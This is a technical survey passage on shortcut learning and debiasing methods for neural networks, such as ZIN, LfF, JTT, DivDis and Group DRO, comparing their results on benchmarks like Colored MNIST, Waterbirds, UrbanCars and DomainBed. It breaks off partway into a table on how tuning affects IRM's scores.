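ZIN, a method by Lin and colleagues, tries to recover environments from side information such as the time or place of a photograph. It searches for the split of the data under which the model's features look least stable, then trains the model to do well despite that split. Lin and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, this identifies the core features under two conditions. The side information must add no information about the label once the core features are known, and for every spurious feature it must allow some split in which that feature's link to the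 label changes.

These conditions matter in practice. When models were trained to recognise types of land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested on data from Africa, standard training scored 58.3%. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as the side information and 62.5% with climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score to climate carrying information about the land cover itself. On CelebA, the task was to recognise smiling, with gender as the cue. With one other annotation of the faces, ZIN had about the same worst-case test accuracy as standard training (47.6%), but with seven it reached 67.3%. IRM reached 75.0% with environments based on gender.

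Group labels supply the missing information more directly because they identify the cue. When no such information is available, a method has to assume something about what shortcuts are like.

### The belief that the shortcut is easier

The most common assumption is that the easier cue is the spurious one. Nam and colleagues' auxiliary biased model relies on it. The assumption is often reasonable; for example, grass is easier to detect than the shape of a cow. But it fails when the easy cue is the core feature, as when colour is the main way to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. A method that steers the network away from colour would then make it worse at the task.

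Lin and colleagues trained models with several methods on both coloured-digit datasets to test what happens when the belief is false. One of the methods, EIIL, first trains a biased model and then uses it to guess the environments.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Nam and colleagues | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
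| IRM, given the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matches IRM when colour is the shortcut, even though it isn't given the environments. When colour is the core feature, EIIL does far worse than standard training because it still treats shape as the feature to keep. EIIL would therefore look as good as IRM on a benchmark where the easy cue is always the spurious one.

The method of Nam and colleagues is meant to avoid the easy cue, colour, but relied on it in both datasets. The flipped labels may be one reason, because the method's second network concentrates on examples that the first gets wrong, and many of those examples here have wrong labels.

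### Why standard training uses a cue it does not need

When labels are noisy, colour can help a network predict them, because shape alone isn't enough. But networks also rely on cues such as colour when the core feature is sufficient. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two causes of this reliance by studying tasks that should be easy, where the core features predict every label, a linear rule on them is enough, and the cue takes only two values and doesn't always match the label.

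They call the first a geometric skew. It affects the max-margin classifier, the linear rule with the smallest weights that still classifies every training example correctly by a set margin. On real images, these weights grow with the training set, perhaps because a larger set includes harder examples. A classifier that uses only shape needs large weights to handle all the images. If it uses colour for the many aligned images, it needs shape only for the few exceptions, so its total weight is smaller.

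Let *r* be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions by shape, divided by the size needed to separate all the images by shape. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that if the cue is coded as +1 or −1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√*r* and 1/*r* − 1. If *r* is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then shifts an image's score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any image at the required distance of 1. As exceptions become more common, *r* approaches 1 and the upper limit on the cue's weight falls toward zero.

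The second cause, a statistical skew, comes from gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains the network. In the first steps, all examples have about the same loss, so each pushes the weights about equally hard. If the cue matches the label in a share *p* of the examples, the net push towards the cue is proportional to 2*p* − 1, which is 0.9 when *p* is 95%. As training continues, the cue's influence relative to that of the core features shrinks only as roughly 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. Halving it requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

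To isolate the statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with the cue matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every reversed one. Exact duplicates don't change the geometry, so any extra reliance on the cue had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the cue on both digits and CIFAR-10.

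The same reasoning suggests a limit to methods that give exceptions more weight. Extra weight can balance the early steps of training, but a few exceptions remain easy to separate however much weight they get, so the geometric skew stays. This fits the earlier result on coloured digits, where more varied exceptions helped more than repeating the same ones often.

A network can also fail when the visible cue is uncorrelated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues gave most pictures of cats and dogs a bluish tint and a minority a greenish one, regardless of the animal. When they made all the test pictures greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They traced the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. Grouping the pictures by tint and label would not have revealed that correlation in advance. Their proofs cover only linear classifiers,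 but the failures in their experiments vary enough that one remedy probably could not prevent them all.

### Finding rules and choosing among them

A method can learn several rules instead of relying on one. The set it learns must then include the right rule, and someone must choose from the set. Roadblocks are one way to find rules. To choose among them, Niu and colleagues suggest taking the model with the higher training accuracy, which assumes that the core feature matches the training labels perfectly while the cue has exceptions.

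That assumption fails on the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues. Suppose roadblocks worked perfectly on them and produced one model that used only colour and one that used only shape. The colour model would be right on 85% of the training labels and the shape model on 75%, so the suggested rule would select the colour model. At test, the colour model would be right 10% of the time and the shape model 75%.

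Flipping a quarter of the labels is extreme, but the rule can fail with much less noise. It selects the wrong model whenever the shape model makes more errors than there are digits whose colour doesn't match their label. In the hardest version of the coloured digits that Niu and colleagues used, only 0.5% of the training digits are such exceptions, so the shape model would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time. Roadblocks scored 66.64% on the test digits. A model that used shape alone and scored this well would do about the same on new digits drawn like the training data, where a model that used colour alone would do better. The shape model could still do better on the training images by memorising them, but a large network can memorise them whichever feature it relies on.

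Fusing the models, which Niu and colleagues recommend as the default, avoids the choice but still uses the shortcut. The simplest kind of fusion averages the two models' probabilities. On the digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, a well-calibrated colour model assigns 85% to the class it predicts, and a well-calibrated shape model assigns 75%. When they disagree, the average for the colour model's class is (85% + 25%) / 2 = 55%. The fused model therefore always predicts the same class as the colour model and, like it, scores 10% at test. Niu and colleagues propose fusing features instead of probabilities, but training a final layer on the same labels would still favour colour, because colour predicts those labels better than shape does.

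Voting is more informative here. The two models would disagree on 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the test images, so a user could notice that something had changed but could not tell from the votes which model to trust.

### Training models to disagree on new data

Two methods from 2022 use unlabelled data from outside the training distribution to find different rules. Like the roadblocks method, they produce several models that fit the training labels, but they compare the models' predictions on the unlabelled data instead of altering images.

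D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains a first model in the standard way. A second model then has to fit the training labels while disagreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. With two classes, the penalty for each unlabelled image is

−log(*p*₁(0) · *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) · *p*₂(0)),

where *p*₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. If both models give the same class 90%, the penalty is about 1.7. If they give opposite classes 90%, it is about 0.2. The argument for the method assumes that some rule is optimal on both the training data and the new data. A user can average the models or choose one with a few labels from the new setting.

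Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, object that two models can disagree on every image and still use the same feature, since one can use colour and the other can use colour with every answer reversed. Their method, DivDis, instead trains several last layers on shared features and makes their predictions on the unlabelled data statistically independent, so that knowing one prediction doesn't help in guessing another. It then uses labels for the images where the predictions differ most, and keeps the last layer that gets the most of these right.

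DivDis can work when the training data contain no exceptions. Lee, Yao and Finn removed every exception from the Waterbirds training set and gave DivDis unlabelled images from the more balanced validation set. Using 16 labels to choose between its rules, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy in the worst group. The better of two independently trained networks, chosen in the same way, reached only 36.0%, so the gain came from making the rules differ. DivDis did less well on the ordinary version of CelebA, scoring 55.0% in the worst group compared with 81.1% for JTT, which trains a second model with more weight on the first one's errors. But JTT's score fell to 40.6% without group labels to tune its settings.

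*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined how much these successes depend on the unlabelled data by varying the share of unlabelled images in which the cue still points to the correct label.

In the coloured-shapes example, this share is 0% if the unlabelled pictures are all green circles and red triangles. The shape rule then disagrees with the colour rule on every picture, which is what D-BAT rewards. If all four combinations are equally common, the share is 50%. This suits DivDis because the two rules' predictions are independent, but D-BAT penalises the agreement and pushes the second model away from shape. If the share is 100%, the unlabelled pictures look like the training pictures and neither method can separate the rules.

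Benoit and colleagues found this pattern on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. D-BAT did best at a share of 0% and DivDis at 50%. At other shares, accuracy fell by up to 30 points, and neither tuning the strength of the disagreement nor training more models recovered the lost accuracy. The researchers always kept the best model in each set, so the drop came entirely from the methods' failure to find the right rule.

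The validation set that Lee, Yao and Finn used for Waterbirds was therefore favourable to DivDis. A hospital or company with unlabelled images can't measure the share exactly, because that requires knowing both the labels and the cue. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the share and mixing the two kinds of loss based on that estimate.

They also proved that diversity alone guarantees very little. A flexible network can fit the training data and still label new images in any way. With 20 new images and two classes, there are 2²⁰ possible labellings, more than a million. One can pick 39 of them so that no two agree on more than half the images and none gets more than half right. To find a useful rule among so many, the network must already be biased towards rules of the right kind.

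That makes the choice of network important. On Waterbirds without exceptions and on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, the best combination of architecture and pretraining beat the second best by 10 to 20 points. Accuracy on ImageNet didn't predict which would be best. The best network can also change with the unlabelled data. In a test of D-BAT on CIFAR-10 designed to show this, a simple fully connected network scored 89.2% and ResNet-18 scored 56.7% with one unlabelled set. With another unlabelled set and the same training data, the simple network scored 55.4% and ResNet-18 scored 77.0%.

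### How often real data meet the assumptions

The proofs establish what follows if an assumption holds, but they can't show how often it holds. Lin and colleagues' theorem guarantees that every dataset has a rival explanation with different core features, but that explanation may be implausible. For example, anyone who knows that the task is to read digits can immediately rule out colour. Ruling out the rival is harder when people don't know which property should decide the answer or haven't noticed the misleading cue.

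In ordinary image classification, people usually assign the labels by looking at the images, so whatever they look at nearly determines the label. Arjovsky and colleagues give this as a reason to expect the core feature to match the labels well. Niu and colleagues' suggestion to keep the better-fitting model is safest on data like these. It is riskier when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result that a network has to predict from an X-ray, because the image may not contain enough information to determine the label.

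The other assumptions are harder to judge from a description of the task. Recorded environments help only if the cue's link to the label varies between them, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that most practical datasets have no more than three or four environments. Unlabelled data help only if they break the correlation by an amount that suits the method. Researchers have to measure these properties in each dataset before they can use a guarantee to judge whether a method is likely to work on it.

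## Controlled experiments that change the shortcut

In most benchmarks for these methods, every image carries the cue and the cue almost always matches the label. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested cues that are weaker or appear in only a few images, which they think is closer to ordinary data. They kept the handwritten digits of Colored MNIST and changed how colour relates to the label. Two well-known methods that beat standard training in the usual setting scored 17 to 27 points below it in the other settings.

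### Measuring how strong and how common a cue is

Kuang and colleagues measure the strength of each value of the spurious feature, such as red, separately. They compare the distribution of labels in the whole dataset with the distribution among the examples that have that value. Their measure, bias magnitude, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard way to express how much two probability distributions differ:

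magnitude of *a* = sum over labels *y* of P(*y*) · ln(P(*y*) / P(*y* given *a*)).

Suppose half of all the coloured shapes are circles, but 95% of the red ones are. The magnitude of red is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.05), or about 0.83. If 60% of the red shapes were circles, it would be only 0.02. The comparison with the whole dataset matters because a cue can look predictive when one label is common. If 95% of all the shapes were circles, about 95% of the red ones would be too, even with no link between colour and shape.

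Bias prevalence is the share of examples whose cue has a magnitude above some threshold. If every shape is red or green and both colours predict the label, prevalence is 1. If nine shapes in ten are grey and grey does not predict the label, prevalence is at most 0.1, and the grey shapes are bias-neutral.

The usual benchmarks have a prevalence of 1. With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang's team measured a prevalence of 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men. Using race as the cue, they measured 0.15 in COMPAS, the output of a commercial program that rates how likely convicted people are to reoffend.

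They also give a mathematical reason to expect low values. When there are two classes and the cue is either present or absent, its presence and absence can both be strong predictors only if the cue is about as common as the class it predicts. Suppose 50 of 100 shapes are circles and 10 are red. Even if all ten red shapes are circles, 40 of the other 90 (44%) are circles too, so knowing that a shape isn't red barely helps predict whether it is a circle.

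But strong and widespread cues do occur in natural data. According to the same paper's appendix, CelebA resembles the usual benchmarks when heavy make-up is the label and gender is the cue. Roadblocks gained 30 points on bias-conflicting portraits in that task. The low figures for COCO and COMPAS show that the usual benchmarks leave out an important kind of dataset, though two datasets can't show how common that kind is.

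### Accuracy when the cue is weak, rare or absent

Kuang and colleagues made four training sets of digits on coloured backgrounds. In the usual set, each of ten colours is paired with a different digit, and 98% of the images with a given colour show its paired digit. In the rare set, only one colour is paired with a digit, also at 98%. In the weak set, all ten colours are paired with digits, but at only 50%. In the unbiased set, colour is unrelated to the digit.

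They then compared standard training with two methods that rely on an auxiliary biased model: Learning from Failure (LfF), the reweighting method of Nam and colleagues, and LDD, the feature-swapping method of Lee and colleagues. The scores are accuracies on bias-conflicting digits, or average accuracies in the unbiased setting.

| Training data | Standard training | LfF | LDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual: strong cue in every image | 48.54% | 65.62% | 68.29% |
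| Rare: strong cue in few images | 85.25% | 57.98% | 66.52% |
| Weak: cue right half the time | 91.13% | 68.41% | 73.87% |
| Unbiased: no cue | 94.14% | 70.19% | 75.24% |

LfF gains 17 points in the setting that resembles its own benchmark and loses 23 to 27 points in the others. The 24-point loss in the unbiased setting, where there is no shortcut, may be the most worrying for users. LfF is meant for people who don't know what the shortcut is, and they often won't know whether there is one.

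Even in the usual setting, LfF did better than standard training on bias-conflicting digits but much worse on bias-aligned digits, scoring 57.16% compared with 99.57%.

Kuang's team describe the weak setting as low in both magnitude and prevalence, but whether prevalence is low depends on the threshold. Their formula gives each colour a magnitude of about 0.37 in this setting, compared with 3.2 in the usual one. At the threshold of 0.1 that they used for COCO, all ten colours would count as biased and prevalence would be 1. They scored this setting with a threshold of zero, so every digit counted as either aligned or conflicting. The rare setting is therefore a cleaner test of prevalence than the weak setting, which mainly tests magnitude.

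They also varied the two properties gradually. As they made the cue stronger, LfF's accuracy first rose and then fell when the cue became extremely strong. As they made more colours predictive, its accuracy generally kept rising.

### Why the example weights go wrong

LfF depends on its auxiliary model learning the shortcut and little else. To encourage this, it trains that model with the loss (1 − *p*^γ)/γ, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label and γ is normally 0.7 (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021, *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*). Compared with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, this multiplies each example's influence by *p*^γ, so the model concentrates on the examples it already predicts well. An example keeps 96% of its influence when *p* is 95%, but only 12% when *p* is 5%.

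If every digit has a telling colour, the easy thing to learn is colour. In the rare setting, most digits have no telling colour, so the auxiliary model can only classify them by learning their shapes. That upsets the weights for the second network, which are

W = CE_b / (CE_d + CE_b),

where CE_b and CE_d are the cross-entropy losses of the auxiliary biased model and the second, debiased network.

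Suppose a red background goes with the digit 6, and the second network currently gives the correct label a probability of 50% on each of the two images below, so CE_d is 0.69 for both.

- A 3 on a red background is bias-conflicting. The auxiliary model predicts a 6 and gives the correct label only 5%, so CE_b is 3.00. The weight is 3.00 / (0.69 + 3.00), or 0.81.
- A 3 on a background that goes with no digit is bias-neutral. The auxiliary model has learned the shape and gives the correct label 95%, so CE_b is 0.05. The weight is 0.05 / (0.69 + 0.05), or 0.07.

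The neutral 3 counts about a twelfth as much as the conflicting 3, even though it is a good image for learning shape because its colour doesn't indicate the digit. When most of the training set consists of such images, the second network has to learn mostly from the remaining ones. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training in the rare setting and found that neutral digits did receive low weights.

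Something similar probably happens in the weak setting. Half of the digits there conflict with their colour, so the auxiliary model can lower its loss by learning shape. Its loss on conflicting digits then falls, and their weight falls too.

### Hiding the core feature from the auxiliary model

Kuang's team propose a fix called Debias in Destruction. They cut each image into squares and shuffle the squares before the auxiliary model trains on it. This destroys the digit's shape but leaves the colour, so the auxiliary model can no longer learn the core feature. The second network still trains on intact images.

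With this change, LfF scored 90.54% on bias-conflicting digits in the rare setting and 91.03% in the weak setting, and it averaged 93.18% on unbiased data. It gained only about a point in the usual setting. The change mostly brings LfF back to the level of standard training. In the rare setting, LfF beat standard training by 5 points on bias-conflicting digits, but its average over all test digits was slightly lower (89.1% against 89.8%).

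The repair worked less well on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which the cue is a type of image corruption. On unbiased data, standard training scored 67.9%, LfF 52.0% and the repaired LfF 57.3%. The researchers think the repair worked less well here because shuffling removes an object's shape but leaves some of its texture and colour, which also help to identify it. How the image is destroyed matters a lot. In the rare setting, shuffling patches of size 8 raised LfF's average accuracy from 54.2% to 63.1%, still below the 65.1% from standard training. None of the eight other options they tried got above 55.8%.

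A user of the repair needn't know the cue but must know roughly what the core feature is, to choose an operation that destroys it. When the task was recognising hair colour in CelebA, for example, the researchers turned the portraits grey instead of shuffling them, and in text they shuffled the words. The repair should fail if the chosen operation also destroys the cue, as shuffling would if the core feature were a digit and the cue were a logo.

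BiasEnsemble, the method from *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, doesn't need this knowledge. It tries to remove the bias-conflicting examples before the auxiliary model trains. LfF with BiasEnsemble scored 80% to 84% in the rare, weak and unbiased settings, much better than LfF alone but 5 to 10 points below standard training.

### Just Train Twice gives mixed results

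The same team also tested Just Train Twice (JTT) on three datasets in which nobody planted the cue. JTT trains a second network, giving more weight to the examples the first one got wrong. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the cue is a negation word such as "not". In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the cue is a mention of a demographic group. In CelebA, the task is to recognise hair colour, and the cue is gender.

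| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | JTT | Repaired JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 76.41% | 73.02% | 75.73% | 78.67% |
| CivilComments | 50.87% | 59.49% | 65.90% | 80.20% |
| CelebA | 45.56% | 73.13% | 81.63% | 91.49% |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy a great deal on CelebA and moderately on CivilComments, but lowered it slightly on MultiNLI. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 80.5%. The repair improved every result but still left JTT below standard training on MultiNLI.

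One possible reason is that JTT had little to correct on MultiNLI. After standard training, the worst group was only about 4 points below the average, compared with 41 points on CivilComments and 50 on CelebA. When a cue causes few of a network's errors, most of the examples that JTT emphasises are probably just difficult or mislabelled. Larger comparisons on natural data give a better idea of how often each outcome occurs.

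### Different scores on the same photographs

Kuang's team and Niu's team both tested methods on BAR, a set of photographs of six actions, but got different scores for the same methods. Standard training scored 35.32% in Kuang's experiments and 49.91% in Niu's, while LDD scored 59.11% and 63.50%, respectively. Roadblocks, which only Niu's team tested, scored 69.51%.

Different starting weights are a likely cause, judging by the appendices to *Rethinking Debiasing*. Both teams used a ResNet-18, but Kuang and colleagues started it from random weights, while Niu and colleagues started from weights trained on ImageNet. This difference should matter because BAR has very few images from which to learn to recognise actions. *Partition-and-Debias* (2023) lists only 1,941 for training and 654 for testing.

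The training images differed too. Kuang's team made 5% of them bias-conflicting and credits this choice to Nam and colleagues, although BAR's original training set reportedly has no such images. Adding these images should have raised the team's scores, so it can't explain why they were lower. Tuning may also partly explain the gap, because Kuang's team used the default settings from each method's original paper, while Niu and colleagues reported the best of 25 combinations of settings for roadblocks.

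No experiment changes these things one at a time, and it is unclear where the baseline scores in the roadblock paper came from, which makes the comparison harder. Still, the results show that a method's advantage depends on the set-up. LDD beat standard training by 24 points in one paper and by 14 in the other. The 20-point gain from roadblocks was measured only in the pretrained set-up, so its size with random starting weights is unknown. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists shortcut mitigation in pretrained networks as an unsolved problem.

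### Networks that switch to a hidden cue

A method can also fail because the network stops using one cue and starts using another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested this in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* with language tasks that contained two planted cues. They trained the network to avoid one cue and gave the training method no information about the other.

The experiments used six tasks. Three involved comparing two number sequences, for example to decide whether the first number in one was greater than the first number in the other. The other three used pairs of sentences and tested synonyms, logic and common sense. In the number tasks, the targeted cue was an inserted "1" or "2" that gave away the answer. The hidden cue was that the last numbers of the two sequences matched for one answer, and the second-to-last numbers matched for the other.

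The three training strategies compared all use a "teacher" that predicts the label from the targeted cue alone and gives the correct label a probability *p*.

- Reweighting scales each example's loss by 1 − *p*, so examples that the cue gives away count for little.
- Product of experts combines the teacher's probabilities with the network's during training. Where the teacher is already right, the network has little left to learn.
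- Confidence regularisation trains the network to be less certain on examples that the cue gives away. If an ordinary network gives the correct label 99% and the teacher gives it 90%, the target falls to 61%.

Ravichander and colleagues measured how often predictions followed each cue, where 0.5 means that the cue had no influence. After standard training, BERT (a 2018 language model) had values from 0.85 to 0.99 for the targeted cue. Reweighting and product of experts brought these values close to 0.5 in all six tasks. Both strategies would have appeared successful if only the targeted cue had been tested.

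Both strategies also increased reliance on the hidden cue in every task. In the common-sense task, reliance rose from 0.73 to 1.00, meaning the network followed the cue every time. The rise was smaller where the core feature was easy to learn, for example from 0.53 to about 0.60 when the network only had to compare two numbers. Confidence regularisation raised reliance on the hidden cue in three tasks and lowered it in the other three, although the paper describes the increase as consistent.

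The strategies did little to help the networks learn the tasks themselves. On test examples with neither cue, no strategy improved accuracy by more than 2.5 points.

Discouraging a shortcut only helps if the network can learn the core feature from the data it has. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the hidden cue, leaving the network no other planted shortcut. Reweighting then raised accuracy in the number-comparison task from 86.7% to 95.5%, but in the common-sense task every strategy stayed close to 50%, about the level of guessing.

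These tasks are artificial, and BERT is tiny compared with language models trained since 2025. Ravichander's team found the same pattern with DeBERTa-large, which is newer and larger, but tested nothing beyond that. The team also targeted a single known cue. A method that discourages everything a simple network can learn might remove both cues at once.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same kind of switching in images. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting a car and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, onto a background. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so does the second object. The two cues are independent, so both match in 90.25% of the images and neither does in 0.25%, which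 is only about 20 of the 8,000 training images reported in the paper's supplement.

The researchers measured how far accuracy fell below in-distribution accuracy when the background was uncommon for that type of car, when the object was, and when both were. These are some of the drops, in points:

| Method | Uncommon background | Uncommon object | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
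| LfF | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT, first network trained for one pass | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for two passes | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Group DRO with labels for one cue, either the background or the object, reduced reliance on that cue and increased reliance on the other. With labels for both cues, it reduced reliance on both. JTT uses no cue labels, and which cue it suppressed depended on when its first network stopped training. After one pass through the training data, that network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%, so its errors were mostly on images where the background suggested the wrong class. After two passes, the network relied about equally on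 both cues, and JTT reduced reliance on the object but increased reliance on the background.

The test set has only 500 images, so about 125 of them show an uncommon object with a common background. On those, LfF and standard training differ by nine images. The 16-point increase for group DRO with background labels is more convincing, at about 20 images. Other methods that used labels for a single cue produced the same pattern.

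None of these methods did worse than standard training when both cues were uncommon. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains how a method can improve the worst case and still hurt other groups. In a simplified linear model, each feature has a strength, and the network classifies an example correctly if the features that point to the correct label outweigh those that point to the wrong one.

Suppose the car has a strength of 3, the background 5 and the object 4. For a car with the usual background and an uncommon object, the total is 3 + 5 − 4 = 4, so the network is right. If training removes the influence of the background, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1 and the network is wrong, because the background no longer offsets the misleading object. For a car with an uncommon background and an uncommon object, the same training raises the total from 3 − 5 − 4 = −6 to −1, which is closer to correct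 but still wrong.

Alavi proved that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy in particular groups. Removing every shortcut isn't always necessary, because the core feature only has to outweigh the ones that remain. Alavi relied on AI assistance for the proofs, but simulations and most results with deep networks are consistent with them. In one test, a ResNet-18 classified images of cats and dogs that contained eight planted cues. Removing four of the cues lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points on images where only some of the other four were misleading.

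That experiment removed cues with exact edits. It is less clear how cues interact during ordinary training. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a training method for transformers, lists this as an open question.

Li and colleagues looked for the same switching in ImageNet. They found that many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese, and that networks use it to recognise cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every validation picture lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. But the evidence that fixing one shortcut makes another worse is weaker for ImageNet than for UrbanCars. For example, training on pictures with altered textures increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the increase is three pictures.

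The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each known type of shortcut, on images in which that cue has been altered. On UrbanCars it reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It needs no labels for individual images, but the user must list the types of shortcut in advance and know how to alter each one.

### Seven cues at once

Shrestha and colleagues used Biased MNIST, which places a digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven cues, including the digit's position and colour, the background texture and the shapes in the other cells, each match the digit in 70% of training images but are unrelated to it in the test set. They compared seven methods using the same network and tuning procedure, and reported accuracy averaged over groups with equal weight.

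Standard training scored 42.0% and LfF 56.6%. The other six methods all scored below standard training, and Group DRO, which uses group labels, came last at 27.2%. On CelebA, where gender was the only cue tested, the order was almost reversed. Group DRO scored 88.5%, standard training 80.3% and LfF 77.8%.

The number of groups helps explain why group DRO did so badly. Seven cues with ten values each give ten million combinations, even before counting the digit. *Partition-and-Debias* reports a training set of 50,000 images, so nearly all of these groups would be empty if a user labelled every cue. Labelling more cues gives a method more information but leaves fewer examples in each group.

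LfF's success is compatible with its poor results when Kuang's team used a weak cue, because seven weak cues can together form a strong one. At least three of the seven point to the right digit in 97% of training images, and the wrong ones rarely agree with each other. A network that combined them could therefore classify more than 95% of the training images without using the digit's shape, which is close to the setting in which LfF does well. Measuring bias magnitude one cue at a time would not reveal this, so a dataset can look only mildly biased and still offer a very effective shortcut.

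The team also tested the methods on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, where nobody can list all the cues. Standard training scored 44.8%, and all five methods that use labels for the cues scored lower, between 24.1% and 39.3%. The two that don't use such labels scored 45.1% and 46.9%.

### What rare and multiple shortcuts would mean for roadblocks

None of these studies tested roadblocks, so applying their results to the framework is an inference. Like LfF, roadblocks need a first network that relies mainly on the shortcut. If the shortcut is rare, that network has to learn core features too, and the autoencoder may then remove them.

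If most of the circles and triangles are grey, the blocked model recognises a grey circle by its outline and predicts (0.95, 0.05), which gives a roadblock loss of about 0.20. There is no colour to remove, so the autoencoder can reduce the loss only by making the outline harder to recognise or by adding noise that confuses this model. In the first case, the explorer has to learn from damaged shapes. On data with no shortcut, the same would be true of every image.

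The closest experimental evidence comes from Alavi, who trained a network to edit images and used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to check that the label still fit. The editing network painted over the objects themselves, and 79% to 92% of those edits passed the CLIP check. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 74.2%, compared with 74.1% for standard training. Roadblocks have no such check and instead limit the changes with a reconstruction loss, but Alavi's result shows that a network trained to edit out shortcuts can easily remove the core feature.

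Niu and colleagues' method may do less damage than LfF. They keep the blocked model and recommend combining it with the explorer, so core features that the blocked model has learned remain available. In their small test on ten ordinary ImageNet classes, where they had planted no cue, accuracy rose slightly.

A dataset with several shortcuts would cause a different problem. On UrbanCars, the blocked model might rely on the background and the explorer on the second object. Both would do well on the training data, but a user who stopped at two models, as Niu and colleagues usually did, would have no model that recognised cars. Further rounds could help, but they risk damaging the images more.

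Kuang's repair might reduce the risk from rare shortcuts. If the blocked model trained on shuffled patches, it could learn little about shape, so the autoencoder would be less likely to remove shape. But the user would have to know in advance that shape is the core feature, which is the kind of assumption that roadblocks are supposed to avoid.

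## Comparisons on natural images and text

Researchers who propose a method usually choose the datasets, baseline and settings for its first test. Three studies removed most of those choices from the inventors' control by running many methods under one protocol. One covered images from several sources and found no method that clearly beat standard training. The other two measured worst-group accuracy and found gains, but these depended heavily on the dataset and on how the researchers chose the settings.

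### DomainBed and a stronger baseline

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods for domain generalisation, where a model trains on data from several sources and must then work on one it has never seen. These sources are called domains, and are the same as IRM's environments. The paper's testbed, DomainBed, began with nine methods, including standard training, and seven image datasets. Two of the datasets are variants of MNIST. The others include PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at different sites.

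For each dataset, the study held out one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the held-out one. It tried each method with 20 random combinations of settings. It repeated the whole process three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

On DomainBed's seven datasets, standard training averaged 67.0% when settings were chosen using held-back data from the training domains. The best alternative, CORAL, which pushes features to have the same mean and covariance in every domain, averaged 67.2%. IRM averaged 66.0%, and group DRO, with domains as the groups, averaged 65.5%. The study also tested two other ways of choosing settings, and no method beat standard training's average by more than a point under any of the three. DomainBed later grew to 14 methods. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed revealed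 that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms.

Standard training in DomainBed also beat the best published results on four of the datasets, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on Office-Home. This was partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used ResNet-50 and strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), while most earlier work on PACS and a similar dataset used the smaller ResNet-18. They point out that rival methods might also improve with these techniques, but when they applied them to every method, the rivals' advantage disappeared. This is a reason to be careful with the roadblock results, since Niu and colleagues copied their standard-training scores from other papers.

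DomainBed has its own weaknesses. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the usual definition of the task ignores pretrained weights. ImageNet contains many photographs, so a domain of photographs isn't really new to a network pretrained on it. A single accuracy score also doesn't show why a method failed, so *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting the error into components.

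### How tuning can create or erase an advantage

DomainBed's results on Colored MNIST show how much can depend on the choice of settings. In the version it uses, by Arjovsky and colleagues, shape predicts the label 75% of the time and colour predicts it 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the domain.

| Data used to choose settings | Standard training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
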